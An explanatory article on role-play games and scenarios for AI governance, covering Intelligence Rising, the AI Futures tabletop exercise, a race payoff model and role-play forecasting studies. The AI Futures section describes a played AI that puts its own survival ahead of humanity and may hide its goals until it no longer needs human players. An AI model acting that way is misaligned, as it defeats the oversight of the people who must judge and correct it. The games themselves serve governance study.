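# Role-play games and written scenarios as ways of thinking about AI governance and creator responsibility

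## What role-play games and written scenarios are

AI governance is the work of deciding how companies and states should build and use artificial intelligence, and who is responsible for the results. Some people who do this work study it through role-play games and written scenarios. In a game, players take the roles of governments, developers (the companies that build the most advanced AI systems) or the AI systems themselves, and their decisions shape what happens next. In a written scenario, an author tells a story of how AI might develop, and readers reason about it. Soldiers and foreign-policy researchers used both methods long before anyone applied them to AI.

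*Intelligence Rising*, a game that grew out of work in Oxford and at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), has four teams, which play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Late in the game, one company's team is close to building a system that could change society irreversibly, but has not finished the safety work. It does not know what its rival has done, because every team commits to its moves for the turn before learning the others' (a sealed move) and can run research in secret. The facilitator, who describes the world to the players and decides what their actions cause, asks the team whether to deploy now or wait. If the team deploys, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

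*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Facilitators gave the deploying team the option of holding back in almost all of them, and no team did so because of imminent safety concerns. Many of the players already knew the arguments about AI safety, and those playing the companies had often made these arguments themselves. Perhaps sensible people cannot resist the pressure of a race even when they see it coming. Or perhaps people play this way when the stakes are imaginary, the session is nearly over and the game has conditions for winning.

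### The formats

Formats differ in how long play lasts and in how someone decides the result of a player's action. This decision, called adjudication, can rely on judgement, rules or dice.

Free-form role-play relies on judgement. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) draws on some thirty years of such games at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. In the standard version, two teams play opposing decision-makers, usually the leaders of two countries. A control group plays everybody else and supplies intelligence reports and natural events. Each team receives a written opening situation and a fact book on what it and its opponent can do. The teams write their moves in ordinary prose. The control group then judges what would probably have followed and creates the next problem from those moves.

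Early AI games worked similarly. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes sessions of four to eight turns, each covering a year or two, in which players picked their roles and could try anything they had time for. The designers wanted play to be realistic but leave some room for the unlikely, so about one action in ten should be one the player considers only 10% likely. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, Chinese preparations for a small city on Mars, and press reports of an artificial general intelligence, with sources' confidence in its safety ranging from 25% to 75%. Sessions ended with a debrief, in which the facilitator revealed the hidden facts and the players explained their decisions and disputed the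 rulings.

In a rule-based game, the designer fixes beforehand what players may do and how scores, tables or dice determine the results. This makes sessions easier to compare. Shubik and Brewer (1971) wrote in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* that nobody can replicate a free-form game, but that a rigid one shuts out interesting branches its designer did not include. Jones agreed that free-form games cannot be replicated. Players who repeat a game have learned from the last round, and new players bring new ideas, so a mechanical comparison fails in both cases. He thought this a small loss for anyone who cares more about the substance of a problem than about tallying outcomes. Avin and colleagues wanted to see patterns but found them hard to pick out in free-form play, so for research they moved to a semi-structured game with set roles and dice.

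The tabletop exercise comes from emergency planning. EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as an informal meeting where an emergency team talks through who would do what, usually with a facilitator's help. AI versions keep the single facilitator and the few hours of guided discussion, and add rival teams. A session of *Intelligence Rising* takes about four hours with four to twelve players, according to the project's own page, CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

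A multi-day wargame offers far more detail but takes far more time and staff. Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimate that preparation takes anywhere from months to over a year. Play can last more than a week, with several facilitators, note-takers and a "white cell", a group that adjudicates. They place the decision game, which takes an hour or two, at the least demanding end of the range. Participants read a prompt, say what they would do and answer questions about their reasons. Their answers usually don't change the story, so a decision game is closer to a structured interview than to role-play.

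These labels overlap. A tabletop exercise can be free-form or run on rules, and *Intelligence Rising* has been both.

A written scenario has no players to challenge what happens. One author, or a small group, decides what every government and company does, and can take months to make the chain of events coherent. The reader can stop at any step and ask whether it would really happen. Games also use and produce scenarios: a free-form game opens with a short one, and Jones noted that a finished game leaves a "synthetic history" that analysts can study.

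### From the Prussian war game to AI

Avin and colleagues trace the serious war game to Prussia in the late 18th century, where it taught military strategy without casualties. A century later, the English writer Wilkinson championed it in the British army. Nineteenth-century games tended to be rigid. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture to the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) described elaborate rule books that determined every outcome, and contrasted them with the "free" war game of more recent years.

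General staffs brought politics into the games, and some used them to plan aggression. Bloomfield, relying on other people's evidence, reported that from the early 1930s the German army's academy held yearly games with politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry as well as officers. In one game, the players considered how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the summer of 1941, Japanese planners played through the coming attack on the United States and anticipated some of the proposals that American diplomats later made.

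RAND's researchers turned political gaming into a research method. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) describes five years of work in RAND's Social Science Division, which had produced an internal paper titled "Toward a Cold War Game" by 1954. Every player had lived for a time in the country whose government he represented, and knew many of its ruling figures. According to Bloomfield, the experimenters soon gave up assigning numbers to political and economic factors because the numbers made the world look simpler than it was. They used umpires to rule on whether a move was plausible, and a separate "nature" team to start new crises when play slowed. Goldhamer and Speier claimed the method was useful for teaching, for testing a strategy before it was tried in the real world, and for finding problems that needed further research.

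Jones credits the free-form game to a different RAND figure, the economist Thomas Schelling, in the mid-1950s. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Jones says Schelling's version responded to complaints that RAND's war games left out politics and that the earlier political games left out military force.

The method soon spread to universities. In the autumn of 1958, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered senior scholars and officials at Endicott House for a three-day game in which ten teams played out a crisis that began with a coup in Poland. Bloomfield, who helped run it, thought such games had succeeded most clearly in teaching and that their use in policy research was more controversial. He called the idea of using them to predict the future "the ultimate temerity", partly because Americans playing Soviet leaders remain Americans.

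Written scenarios have their own history, also with roots at RAND. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the RAND strategist Herman Kahn as a pioneer of scenario analysis in the 1960s. The aim was to prepare for plausible but unlikely futures. Royal Dutch Shell then used scenarios around the 1973 oil crisis and came through it much better than other oil companies. This made the technique popular in business, although one company's success is weak evidence that a method works.

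*Intelligence Rising* grew out of AI strategy role-plays that began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of CSER visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page in a three-person role-play of AI futures. CSER records that it "did not end well". Avin and others kept running free-form games, more than thirty by early 2020, each with three to seventy people. A five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first full set of rules, and a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has looked after the game since 2022.

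### When role-play suits a question

Role-play is slow and uses up the time of busy people, so it needs a reason. Avin and colleagues take three conditions from a 1996 essay by E. A. Parson, who recommended role-play where the stakes are high and the usual aids to decision-making cannot cope with the complexity:

- *The outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties.* How much testing a developer does may depend on how close it believes its rival to be, and the rival is making the same guess.
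- *The options are unclear or poorly known.* Nobody has a settled list of what a government can do about a company on the verge of a dangerous system. Players have to invent moves as well as choose between them.
- *Many complex organisations may have to work together.* For AI these include ministries, armed forces, companies and international bodies, each with its own habits.

They add two more from the forecasting researcher J. S. Armstrong:

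- *People expect large changes.* If the changes will be small, a forecaster can extrapolate from past cases and needs no game.
- *The decision-makers are in conflict.* Avin and colleagues argue that friction between opponents pushes players towards surprising ideas that a lone expert would miss.

AI governance easily meets all five conditions if one assumes that AI will bring large changes within the period of play. The designers of the Cambridge game made that assumption. They chose a fast timeline partly because role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, and they tell players about this bias in every debrief. Role-play therefore suits AI governance partly because of the timeline they chose.

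The five conditions also show more about where other methods fail than about whether role-play succeeds. Jones's stricter test was that a free-form game needs some existing knowledge of the parties and the norms by which they act, and players who have that knowledge. Without them, he wrote, a game is at best training and at worst useless. AI games have trouble meeting this test. Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what an American president cares about, but often had no such idea for a technology company's chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory.

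### What policy games are for

A game that suits its question can still fail if nobody has decided its purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a 2020 study of games for policy in which Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguished four purposes.

A game for *system exploration* brings experts together to draw out how each thinks a problem works and how it may develop. It produces a map of their beliefs, including where they disagree. A game of *alternative conditions* puts players in similar situations that differ in one or more conditions. For example, organisers might run a dozen sessions in which governments can inspect each other's AI projects and a dozen in which they cannot, then compare the decisions. In a game for *innovation*, players look for options that break with current policy. In a game for *evaluation*, the organisers judge participants' actions against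 a standard, for instance by checking whether a team playing a developer keeps to the real company's published safety policy.

All four involve collecting data, but they need very different data. A single good session may be enough to find one new policy option. Comparing conditions requires many sessions that differ only in the condition being compared, which is hard to achieve with free-form play. The scheme leaves out teaching, although an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists it with exploration and analysis as one of three main uses of wargames.

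*Intelligence Rising* is mainly a teaching game. The research findings from its 43 sessions come from a structured exercise in which three senior facilitators recorded what they remembered and had noticed. No team ever delayed deployment. This pattern is striking, but it comes from a classroom, and nobody varied the conditions to find out what would have made a team wait. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, is similarly modest about wargames in general. It says they do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain how and why players reached a particular result.

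### The dispute over their worth

People disagree about what games and stories can teach about governing AI and about what its creators owe to everyone else. One view is that the pressures on players are similar enough to those on real leaders that play can reveal incentives nobody had spelled out. Another is that games prepare people, since someone who has already mishandled an imaginary crisis will be less surprised by a real one. Some value games and stories above all for their effect on the people who build AI, who may learn responsibility by experiencing the consequences of a decision before they make it. Sceptics reply that players and readers get back whatever assumptions the designer put in, and even Jones, a lifelong practitioner, conceded that games reflect their designer's point of view to an unusual degree.

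Much of the disagreement is about three questions on which there is at least some evidence: whether players choose as real leaders would, whether a person or a machine can convincingly play an AI system that does not yet exist, and whether playing a game or reading a scenario improves anyone's judgement.

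## How secret positions and forced choices work in a game

How closely players' choices match those of real leaders depends partly on what the players know and what they have to decide. An observer would learn little from players who could see everything and put off every hard decision. Designers of AI games therefore give players secret positions, which are goals, facts or moves that only one player knows. They also build in forced choices, points at which a player must commit to one of a few options and cannot delay.

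### One turn of *Intelligence Rising*

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two more usually play Alphabet, which owns Google, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* cites OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples of companies played by 2025. Facilitators can add another company if more people turn up. A team usually has two or three members. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, each of eight players had a named job. A government team had a president and a defence minister, and a company team had a chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory, so teammates could disagree with each other before dealing with other teams.

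Each team has four scores. Hard power is military strength. Soft power is influence over public opinion, legislation and world events. Cyber power covers hacking and defending against it, and a budget pays for staff and for raising the other scores. Each team also has a stock of "AI talent", which represents its researchers. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, a turn takes about half an hour and a session has four to six of them. Each turn covers two years of the imagined future and has four steps:

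1. *The teams negotiate.* They can do this in private. In online sessions, many video calls and private messages run in parallel, and facilitators find it hard to keep track of them all. A team can promise money, researchers or restraint, and can break the promise a few minutes later.
2. *Each team chooses two policy actions.* Players write these in their own words and can attempt anything their scores might support, such as passing a law, poaching staff, hacking a rival or sending warships. At least one of the two must be public.
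3. *Each team assigns its researchers.* They can work on basic technology or turn existing technology into products and capabilities. Every researcher must have a project, so a team cannot simply stop work for a turn.
4. *The facilitator adjudicates.* All the moves take effect at once. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. The facilitator then tells the story of what happened.

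The limit of two policy actions creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an attention economy. A government may want to answer a propaganda campaign, protect its laboratories from spies and negotiate a treaty in the same two years, but it can do only two of these.

Because the moves are sealed, nobody can see a rival's move before choosing their own. A team can also keep a policy action or its research secret after the turn ends. The facilitator then works out the result in private and tells only that team.

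In an invented turn, Alphabet's team promises the American team that it will spend the next two years on harmless products, and in return the American team drops a plan to regulate it. Alphabet publicly announces a programme of responsible research, then secretly assigns all its researchers to the next level of AI technology. The Chinese team publicly proposes a treaty and secretly hacks Alphabet. It rolls a 5, and the facilitator privately tells the team what Alphabet's researchers are really doing.

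At the start of the next turn, the American team still believes the promise, the Chinese team knows it was false, and Alphabet's team doesn't know that anyone has found out. China's players could expose Alphabet, blackmail it or start their own secret project. The teams don't have to be unusually suspicious to reach this point. Each has acted on the part of the story it could see, and only the facilitator has seen all of it.

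### Global stability

All the teams also share a global stability score, and everyone loses if it reaches zero. The 2020 version had an earlier form of this score, called "world chaos". Its designers used it as a catch-all for the harm that AI does to people who have no say in its development, including the possibility that excitement about AI distracts governments from inequality or climate change.

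Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe stability falling from 7 to 2 or 3 during play. The early losses have little immediate effect, but by the time a company is close to the most powerful systems, another war or crisis could end the game for everyone. That is also when the teams have the most to gain from aggressive moves.

The rules make this fall likely. A successful product adds to one company's budget, but the damage it does affects everyone. The designers wrote a set of "concerns", harmful consequences of particular AI applications that players can reduce by spending actions on them. They designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns for governments to deal with, unless the governments regulate early or invest in foresight. A government that spends both its actions on last turn's concerns has none left to prevent the next ones.

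### The technology tree and the final roll

The designers draw up a "technology tree" in advance so that players do not have to invent the science. It shows which discoveries lead to which others and what a team can build with each. The 2020 tree had many branches, which the designers later reduced to two lanes of four levels each. One lane covers systems that handle language and model the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in increasingly complex environments.

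Reaching a level unlocks new cards. The slides show three from the first level of the language lane. A research paper on a general language model adds one to its owner's talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda, which the designers class as a capability, adds one to soft power.

The paper's reward matters most over several turns. In the 2020 rules, each unit of talent on a project gave the team one die. If a breakthrough takes at least one roll of 5 or 6, two researchers have a 56% chance of getting it and five have an 87% chance. A team that wins an extra researcher early has better odds in every later turn, which helps it win more researchers. The designers had DeepMind, Alphabet's London laboratory, in mind. In 2019 they saw talented researchers gathering there and its breakthroughs attracting still more. They have since written that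 the rise of competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic weakened the idea that one laboratory takes everything, and that computing power has become a dominant source of advantage.

With the same dice, a team also has better odds if it concentrates on one project. A team with six researchers has a 91% chance of success if it puts them all on one project. If it splits them evenly between two, it has a 70% chance at each and only about an even chance of completing both. A company that wants both a more powerful system and the work that would make it safe therefore has to choose which to neglect, and its rivals may not be able to see what it chose.

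At the fourth level, a team can build one of two systems that would change society irreversibly. One is artificial general intelligence, which in this game means a single system that pursues its own goals. The other, "comprehensive AI services", is a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work. A team wins by developing either one safely, but if any team develops one without adequate safety measures, every team loses.

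The team with the system must then deploy it or wait. Before rolling the dice for safety, the facilitator estimates how safe the system is, based on what the team has done. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that facilitators have differed somewhat in how they judge the safety of advanced systems, and also in how they judge the nationalisation of a company. A team therefore cannot look up its exact odds in the rules and has to decide with only a rough idea of them, as a real developer would.

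Waiting is risky because a rival may deploy first, perhaps with a system it developed in secret. A team can also win without advanced AI by holding a three-point lead in one of the four scores for a full turn, so a company or government that delays may lose to a rival's army or hackers. None of the winning conditions on the slides rewards a team for keeping the world stable, and none lets all four teams win together.

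In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, a prepared set of policies for governing advanced AI that reflects newer research. Their review of 43 sessions excludes games that used it. An abridged session takes about three hours, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the shorter version "just doesn't work".

### Treaties and secret defection

Players who see where the race is heading often think of a treaty. A typical one might stop work on the fourth level until all the signatories agree that it is safe. Most classroom discussions would end once the text was agreed, but in *Intelligence Rising*, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it, the facilitator then secretly checks whether any signatory will defect, meaning break the agreement for its own advantage.

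The check makes each team that signed the treaty decide whether to comply, weighing its promise against a specific advantage and knowing that the others may not find out if it breaks the treaty. Without the check, a team that signed in good faith and then turned to other business would comply by default, and nobody would learn whether it had been tempted. Players who understand the procedure also know that every other signatory has the same opportunity to break the treaty.

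An honest team therefore has a reason for doubt even when nobody has cheated. It can ignore the doubt, spend one of its two actions on inspections or spying, or defect in case the others already have. Each option has a drawback, and the players have a few minutes to choose. Secrecy's main contribution to a game is that players must decide what to do about their distrust before the next turn, whereas in a seminar they could simply say that rival powers distrust each other.

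When the facilitator offers players a chance to cheat, they learn that cheating is an expected part of the game, and some players who would never have thought of it themselves may accept. A high rate of defection would then reflect the check as well as the players.

*Intelligence Rising* mainly hides what teams do. Everyone knows the conditions for winning, so players can usually guess what their rivals want. Other designers hide the goals as well. The EA Forum post *agi development role playing game* describes a game with almost the same cast, for eight to twenty players, with five rounds of three years each. One group plays the AI safety research community. The organisers secretly give each group its own goals, resources and weaknesses, so a player who catches a rival in a lie still has to work out what the rival was trying to achieve.

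### The AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, keeps the AI's goals secret in its tabletop exercise. The exercise is based on *AI 2027*, a written scenario that the group published in 2025, drawing on more than a dozen earlier tabletop exercises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has run more than thirty versions of the exercise, which takes four hours and suits eight to fourteen people. Past players include researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

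Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the system's weights, the long list of numbers that determines how it behaves, and can run its own copy. AI is already speeding up AI research in both countries. Because the theft has happened and the race has started, players can only decide how to respond.

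The designers chose this opening because it is the last point in their scenario that they consider close to a robust prediction. They doubt that governments will intervene heavily before a company automates research engineering, or that any company's security will soon be good enough to keep China out. After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme measures, and they leave those decisions to the players.

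Steven Adler, an AI researcher who has played the exercise, describes a dozen people around a conference table. One played the American president, another played the chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted thirty minutes and covered a few months.

A round of *Intelligence Rising* takes about as long but covers two years, which changes what players can be asked to decide. A government with two years between decisions can pass a law and see it take effect, while one with three or four months is mostly limited to emergency powers, threats and whatever its agencies already have ready.

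The exercises also differ in what drives AI progress. In *Intelligence Rising*, AI advances when a team assigns researchers to it and rolls well. In the AI Futures exercise, AI improves at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts, and the players choose how to respond. This keeps attention on the politics of a very fast transition, but the exercise doesn't test whether the transition would be that fast.

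Adler played the AI and first rolled dice to determine what his character valued. The roll could make the AI share human values or make it misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developer intended. Adler's AI was not malicious, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. It became more capable each round, including at training even more powerful systems.

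Rolling dice for the AI's goals makes them harder for the other players to guess. If the AI's player chose them, the result would depend on that person's opinion about whether AI is dangerous, and colleagues who knew the opinion could guess the goals. If the designers fixed them, anyone who had played before would know what to expect. With dice, the other players have to judge the AI by what it does and offers. A helpful AI might share their aims, or it might be waiting until it no longer needs the other players. Rolling dice doesn't ensure that a person can play such a system convincingly.

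*Intelligence Rising* handles the same uncertainty differently, because nobody knows whether the system is safe until the final roll, and questioning can't reveal it. The developer can only improve the odds, which makes the final roll a decision under risk. In the AI Futures exercise, players face a problem of trust, because one person at the table has known the answer since the first few minutes and may have good reason to hide it. The other players can set traps for the AI, ask it to report on its copies, or refuse to give it more power until it has proved itself.

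### An example with two developers

A much simpler game shows how secrecy and forced choices combine. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

Two developers are each close to finishing a powerful system, and each must choose whether to hurry or take the time to be careful. A hurried system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one has a 5% chance. If only one developer hurries, it finishes first and only its system is deployed. If both make the same choice, both deploy, and each system may cause a disaster independently of the other.

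Success earns 100 points, which the two developers share if both deploy. A developer that loses the race alone gets −50. After a disaster there is no prize, and each developer loses L points, whoever caused it. L is 200 for a cautious player and 100 for a reckless one, who cares less about disaster.

If two cautious players both wait, there is about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) that both systems are safe and each player gets 50 points. Otherwise each loses 200. Each player's average score is 0.9025 × 50 − 0.0975 × 200 ≈ 25.6. A cautious player who hurries alone gets 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 on average. The same method gives the rest of the table.

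| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Chance of disaster | Average for a cautious player | Average for a reckless player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 9.75% | 25.6 | 35.4 |
| Hurry | Wait | 30% | 10 | 40 |
| Wait | Hurry | 30% | −95 | −65 |
| Hurry | Hurry | 51% | −77.5 | −26.5 |

A reckless player always hurries, whatever they believe about the rival. Hurrying gives 40 instead of 35.4 if the rival waits, and −26.5 instead of −65 if the rival hurries.

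A cautious player wants to do whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, waiting is better by 15.6 points. If the rival hurries, waiting is worse by 17.5, because the disaster may happen anyway and the player has also lost the race. Let p be the probability that the rival hurries. Waiting is the better choice only if

15.6 × (1 − p) > 17.5 × p,

which holds when p is below about 47%. A cautious player who thinks the rival slightly more likely to wait than to hurry should therefore wait. One who thinks the chances are even should hurry, despite regarding a disaster as four times as bad as losing the race.

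To add a secret position, each player draws a card marked "cautious" or "reckless" before play and shows it to nobody. Both players know what share of the cards are reckless. They then make sealed moves.

If 40% of the cards are reckless, cautious players can wait, because the chance of meeting a reckless rival is below the limit of 47%. Waiting then gives −22.6 on average, against −25 for hurrying. This small advantage depends on each cautious player expecting other cautious players to wait. If they all expect each other to hurry, hurrying becomes the better choice for each of them, and they all hurry.

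If half the cards are reckless, at least half of all rivals will hurry whatever the cautious players do, so every cautious player hurries too. Even two players who both hold cautious cards will hurry, because each is responding sensibly to the possibility that the other is reckless. Each of them gets an average of −77.5 when they could have had 25.6, and their chance of disaster is 51% instead of just under 10%.

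Talking beforehand does not help much. Cautious and reckless players are both better off if the rival waits, so both have a reason to promise to wait and to sound sincere. A reckless player gains a lot from being believed, since its average rises from −26.5 to 40 if the rival waits. Because both kinds of player would make the same promise, the listener can't use it to tell which kind is speaking. The private negotiations in *Intelligence Rising* have this problem unless the teams can back their promises with a sacrifice or with something others can verify, such as inspections.

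### What happens when players show their cards

Suppose both players must turn their cards face up before they choose. Two cautious players can now see that neither wants to race. They still have to trust each other to wait, but the main reason for doubt is gone, and both know that waiting together is much better.

A cautious player who learns that the rival is reckless can be certain the rival will hurry. The cautious player then hurries too, since hurrying scores −77.5 and waiting scores −95. As a result, two hurried systems are released instead of one, and the chance of disaster is 51% rather than 30%.

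Openness can therefore make the world safer or more dangerous. Assume players meet at random and cautious players wait whenever waiting can work. If half the cards are reckless, showing them cuts the overall chance of disaster from 51% to 41%, because pairs of cautious players stop racing. If 40% are reckless, showing them raises the chance from 26% to 36%, because cautious players would have waited anyway and openness only gives them a reason to race against reckless ones. Openness leaves cautious players better off on average in both cases, even when it raises the risk to everyone else.

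The sealed moves matter as much as the hidden cards. Suppose the cards stay hidden but one developer has to move first, in public, and cannot change its mind. If it hurries, its rival will hurry too, whichever card the rival holds, but if it waits, a cautious rival will also wait. With half the cards reckless, a cautious first player gets −34.7 on average by waiting and −77.5 by hurrying, so it waits. Even a reckless first player does better by waiting, averaging −14.8 instead of −26.5. The overall chance of disaster drops to about 20%. The only change is that one player can see what the other has done, which is what treaty inspections are supposed to achieve.

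The example also shows why a facilitator needs a debrief. An observer who sees two developers hurry cannot tell whether they were reckless or frightened of each other. The difference matters because inspections might reassure frightened developers but would not restrain reckless ones. The facilitator can find out which they were only by seeing the cards or getting honest answers about why each player hurried.

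A forced choice can show how much a player will give up to be cautious, which an interview cannot. Before the cards are dealt, almost anyone would agree that nobody should release a system with a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and agreeing loses them no points. In the game, a cautious player who acts on that view gives up 17.5 points whenever the rival hurries. If half the rivals are reckless and the player waits anyway, that player must regard a disaster as even worse than the scoring makes it, or care about something the score leaves out, such as not having been the one who caused it.

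This works only because the player cannot choose a third option. If the rules allowed a developer to postpone the decision until an independent laboratory had tested both systems, most cautious players would do that, and nobody would learn how much they would sacrifice to avoid a disaster. Real leaders would often look for such an option, though, so a designer who removes it gets a clearer answer but to a narrower question. *Intelligence Rising* restricts players only partly. They can invent policies, propose inspections or threaten a rival until the last turn, but a team with a finished system must eventually say whether it will deploy it. The answers also depend on the payoffs, since different ones could make even reckless players wait.

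## The case that games reveal incentives

In the example with two developers, both could be cautious and still end up in a race neither wanted, and a table with four outcomes was enough to show why. A real race involves more parties and far more moves than a table can hold. Some researchers believe the best way to see where such a race leads is to have people act it out.

Avin and colleagues argue that one expert cannot think through several parties who keep reacting to one another, and therefore tends to extrapolate linearly from the present. If four teams each had only two options per turn, a single turn could go 16 ways, and five turns could go about a million (16⁵ = 1,048,576). In a game, each player only has to decide what to do next, given what the others have just done, so nobody has to search through all these possibilities. Together, the players produce a sequence of events that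 none of them planned.

On this view, a game can expose incentives that nobody had stated. A player who sincerely wanted a treaty may discover two turns later that keeping it would give a rival the lead, and may then do something that neither the player nor the designer expected. This is useful only if groups playing roles tend to act as people in those positions really would. Researchers can hardly check this for AI, because most of the events in the games have not happened, but they can check it for ordinary disputes whose outcomes they know.

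### Acting out real disputes

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, gave groups descriptions of real disputes up to the point of decision and had them act out the rest. Across the five situations in his 2001 chapter on role playing, the groups reached the actual decision in 56% of 143 attempts, while people who only gave an opinion predicted it in 16% of 172 attempts.

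Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, added a tougher competitor. Game theorists study mathematically how parties with conflicting interests should choose, so they might be expected to forecast conflicts well. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared their predictions with role-play and with plain opinion on six conflicts. Four were Armstrong's:

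- Dutch artists wanted more financial support from their government.
- An appliance maker proposed selling its products through supermarkets.
- American football players demanded a share of the team owners' revenue.
- A drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its own products.

Green wrote the other two. In one, managers at British Steel disagreed about buying new plants, and in the other, nurses went on strike over pay.

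Everyone received the same description and the same list of possible decisions. One group picked the outcome they thought most likely. The game theorists did the same and could take as long as they wanted. The role-players, mostly university students with no experience of the dispute, read a description of their own role before they read about the conflict. In the two conflicts that Green wrote, they then put on name badges and met in character, usually for an hour or less. Those playing the nurses and their managers had thirty minutes to agree before they had to accept a mediator, a rule based on an employment law that was new at the time of the real strike. Each role-playing group's decision counted as one forecast.

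Averaged across the six conflicts, 64% of the 158 role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% of the 99 forecasts by 21 game theorists and 28% of the 207 forecasts by people giving an opinion. Picking at random from the lists would have been correct 27% of the time.

The drug company case was the only one in which game theorists predicted the outcome more accurately than role-players, by 84% to 76%. All the players in that case sat on the same board, and consumers had no representative, so there was little interaction to act out. Playing the role still made a large difference, since 76% of the groups playing the board made the same decision it had, while only 34% of the people judging the case from outside predicted that decision. Of the six conflicts, this one is the closest to a developer's decision about deployment, because the people the product affects are not represented.

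### Objections from game theorists

Green had invited 558 game theorists, and only 21 returned a completed questionnaire. Most of those who gave a reason for declining said they were too busy, but ten said that game theory did not suit these problems or that they had too little information to apply it. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Many participants seem to have used little game theory. Five students who had taken game theory courses rated the experts' accounts of their reasoning, and the average score for applying the theory was 2.2 out of 10.

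Green replied that he had tested how game theorists handle a practical forecasting problem, which is what a client would pay for. More experience did not make their forecasts more accurate, and more time made almost no difference.

Two published commentaries, one by Erev, Roth, Slonim and Barron and the other by Goodwin, suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better than those Green had chosen. In his own commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argued instead that the design had favoured the game theorists and that the true advantage of role-play was probably larger. Armstrong was not a neutral commentator, since four of the six cases and much of the data were his. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that none of the commentators' concerns threatened his conclusion.

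*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gave a better reply by adding new cases. Green looked up studies in which game theorists had made predictions about real conflicts, worked out which kinds of conflict they preferred, and added three that fitted: an employee's grievance about her pay grade, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and the 1975 dispute that brought Iraq and Syria close to war over the water of the Euphrates. He left out the drug company because its case had no opposing parties who could interact. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight conflicts.

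| Conflict | Random choice | Opinion | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
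| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the new cases, averaging 39%, but over all eight they were no more accurate than students giving an opinion. Role-play was the most accurate method in every case. If role-play and game theory were equally good, the chance of role-play winning all eight comparisons would be 1 in 256. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners had typically guessed that game theorists would be right half the time and inexperienced role-players 40% of the time.

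Eight conflicts are a small sample, as Green acknowledged, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on which conflicts are included. Role-play beat opinion by an average of 44 percentage points in the three that came from Armstrong, and by 23 points in the five that Green wrote. The role-players did no worse in Green's cases, but people giving an opinion did much better. Armstrong told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that in more than forty years of forecasting he had never seen a method improve accuracy so much. He was describing a smaller set of five conflicts, in which opinion was right only 27% of the time.

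Forecasters in Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, came closer with another method. They worked systematically from similar past conflicts and were right 45% of the time. This is probably cheaper than assembling a group of players, but a race to build systems that could transform society has few close precedents to work from.

A single role-play was still wrong almost four times in ten. When Green combined the forecasts from all the groups that played each conflict, the result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. A designer who wants to know what a situation encourages people to do should therefore run it many times with different players and look for what recurs.

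### Why imagining the other side is not enough

Role-players might do well just because they look at the dispute from someone else's point of view. If so, an expert could do as well without a game by imagining what the other side would do, as negotiation handbooks often recommend. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this on nine conflicts. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students to consider how each party saw the situation and then predict the decision.

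The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, when guessing would have scored 28%. Groups of inexperienced players who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. Discussion doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in Green's thesis, forecasters who worked together were no more accurate than those who worked alone. Besides discussing the conflicts, the role-players faced opponents who responded to them.

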